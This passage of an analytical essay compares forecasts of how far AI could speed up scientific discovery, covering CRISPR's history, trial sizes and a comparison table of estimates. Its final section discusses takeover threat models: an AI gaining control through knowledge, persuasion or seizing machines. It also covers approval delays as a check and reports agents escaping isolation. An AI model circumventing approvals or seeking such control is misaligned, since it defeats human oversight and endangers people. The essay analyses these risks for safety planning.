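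5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Only the last limit is permanent. In time, an AI might develop a test on cells that replaces one on animals, help build a bigger accelerator, or find ways to improve the trial system. Amodei expects the other limits to hold AI back strongly at first, then less as it finds ways around them. Because of the limits, he also expects self-improvement to matter less for science than many people imagine.

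He guesses that AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, which would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Many projects were cheap, and many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, he says CRISPR was known as part of bacterial immune systems from the 1980s but took another 25 years to become a gene-editing tool.

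The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. Japanese researchers reported the repeated DNA in 1987 without knowing what it was for. In 2005 three groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that it protects bacteria. In 2012 researchers showed that they could program the system to cut chosen DNA. A better thinker might have spotted the match with viruses as soon as enough viral sequences existed, and saved some years. But part of the 25 years went into collecting those sequences and running the experiments. And when the same people make several discoveries, the reason may be the money and better equipment that come with success, as well as skill.

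Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten and a hundred in one are both a hundredfold speed-up, so his objection is to the shorter period rather than the multiple. He thinks that some experiments and equipment need a minimum time and a minimum number of attempts. If a cure took five successive attempts of a year each, it would take five years however much other research was done in parallel. Considering these minimum times is more useful than estimating a single multiple, because it separates how much an AI could learn in total from how soon it could learn any particular thing.

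Amodei's estimate also depends on trials becoming much shorter. He assumes they would take about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, which would use up most of the five to ten years in his estimate. He warns that AI would overload the present system, and wants regulators to decide now what they would need in order to accept simulated toxicity tests, early markers, and comparison groups built from existing data.

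Amodei is right that better drugs would need smaller trials. By the formula in the last section, a trial must record about 630 deaths to detect a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth, but only about 65 to detect one that halves it. Smaller trials would not shorten the wait for benefits that take decades to appear. Amodei concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone knowing it yet.

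In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei kept the same description of powerful AI, including the warning that the physical world's response time might limit it. He also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help, though doing so would not shorten a trial.

### The slow end

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Even if the methods improve quickly, product development and adoption depend on experience with real users, and people have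 good reason to gain that experience slowly in risky settings such as hospitals.

Their argument is stronger for using knowledge than for discovering it. A laboratory can act on an AI's suggestion long before hospitals adopt it, and one good experiment can settle a question for everyone. But some knowledge comes only from use, such as how a treatment works in ordinary hospitals.

Luuk, whose simulation gave every test a fixed duration, also belongs at the slow end. His claim is more modest than it sounds, because he calls a change fast if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months to years. By that standard, even a century of biology in five years would count as slow. His ninefold gain for a superintelligent agent on physical tests is close to Amodei's tenfold, but this is a coincidence, because the ninefold figure depends on the two levels of intelligence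 he chose to compare.

At the bottom of the range, Chan and colleagues caution that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. They don't say how likely this is, and they also think an intelligence explosion could bring some benefits forward by decades.

| Source | Multiple | Period | Assumption about experiments | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore and Goertzel | About 1,000 | One year | Their speed is not a significant limit | Important research still waits months for results after AI does the thinking |
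| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 or more | Ten years, from soon after AI matches human research effort | Ten times as much extra thinking makes up for limits on experiments and equipment | AI research effort grows ten-thousand-fold but progress hardly speeds up until laboratories expand |
| Amodei | At least 10, in biology | Five to ten years after powerful AI | Each test has a minimum time, but many can run at once | Major new tools still arrive about once a year, several years after powerful AI |
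| Luuk | At most 9 for the main pair of minds he compares | No date | Every test takes a fixed time | AI repeatedly makes decisive physical tests much shorter, or settles many questions with one test |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given | Decades | Learning from real use is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous | AI transforms medicine or transport within a few years of becoming able to |
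| Chan and colleagues (a caveat) | Possibly little above 1 | None given | Experiments, supply chains and regulation may take too long | New drugs and materials arrive many times faster soon after AI surpasses people in general |

The tests in the last column follow from the estimates, but most of the writers did not propose them. Almost none can be run today because they require AI that can do nearly all the thinking in research.

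The middle estimates are closer together than they look. Amodei suggests a speedup of about ten times, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, at least if laboratories keep up. The hypothetical project in the biomedical study by Hebenstreit and colleagues also became ten times as fast once robots did most of the laboratory work. However, these estimates share untested assumptions about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

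### Would slow discovery give people time to respond?

People care about the speed of discovery partly because a very capable AI might become dangerous before anyone could react. Luuk breaks this scenario into four steps. The AI must be superintelligent, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, and turn that knowledge into control over something that matters. Then the AI or the people who direct it must misuse that control. If the missing knowledge is about the physical world, acquiring it takes months or years, so a sudden catastrophe of this kind can't happen.

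During that time, people would have a good chance to notice, because physical experiments need rooms, materials, equipment and usually workers, and suppliers or inspectors can see some of that activity. Governments could restrict access to sensitive laboratories, and researchers could work on defences. Luuk therefore recommends that developers limit what AI systems may do and which dangerous knowledge they can reach, which he thinks would protect people more than limiting the systems' intelligence.

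He also simulated making the agent wait for approval before some of its tests. In the digital setting, these delays cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent pursues few bad ideas, so waiting takes up a larger share of its time. But the delays work only if the agent can't get around the approval, and agents have escaped restrictions before, as when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face.

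Someone could accept everything Luuk says about experiments and still expect little warning, because two of the three routes to danger he describes don't involve slow discovery. In one, the knowledge and means to do harm already exist, and only an access restriction prevents their use. In the other, the harmful action is purely digital, so the AI can test its ideas as fast as computers run. Amodei adds that an AI may not need a body to have great influence, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. An AI that persuaded people or took over existing machines would not have to wait for new scientific discoveries.

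Defences don't always keep pace either. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders could both work at AI speed in computer security, but in biology a disease spreads by itself, while people still have to make and distribute a vaccine. The order of discoveries matters too, because a model with dangerous biological skills might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. But they note that society would have more time if AI surpassed people in only a few narrow fields at first, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

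Even when a danger depends on new physical knowledge, slow experiments may not leave enough time to prepare for it. If progress were ten times faster, thirty years of warning would shrink to three. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century at ten times its actual speed. The first atomic bomb test would have come less than a year after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

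Slow experiments also delay only the first discovery. After one laboratory spends two years learning how to do something, it can send the instructions to every copy of an AI within seconds. The time to respond then depends on how long the knowledge stays secret and how much equipment it takes to use it.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much harm existing knowledge already makes possible. Settling that would take careful tests of what particular AI systems can do with the information and access they have, because a general estimate of scientific progress can't show this. Evaluators may be unable, for good reason, to publish all the results.
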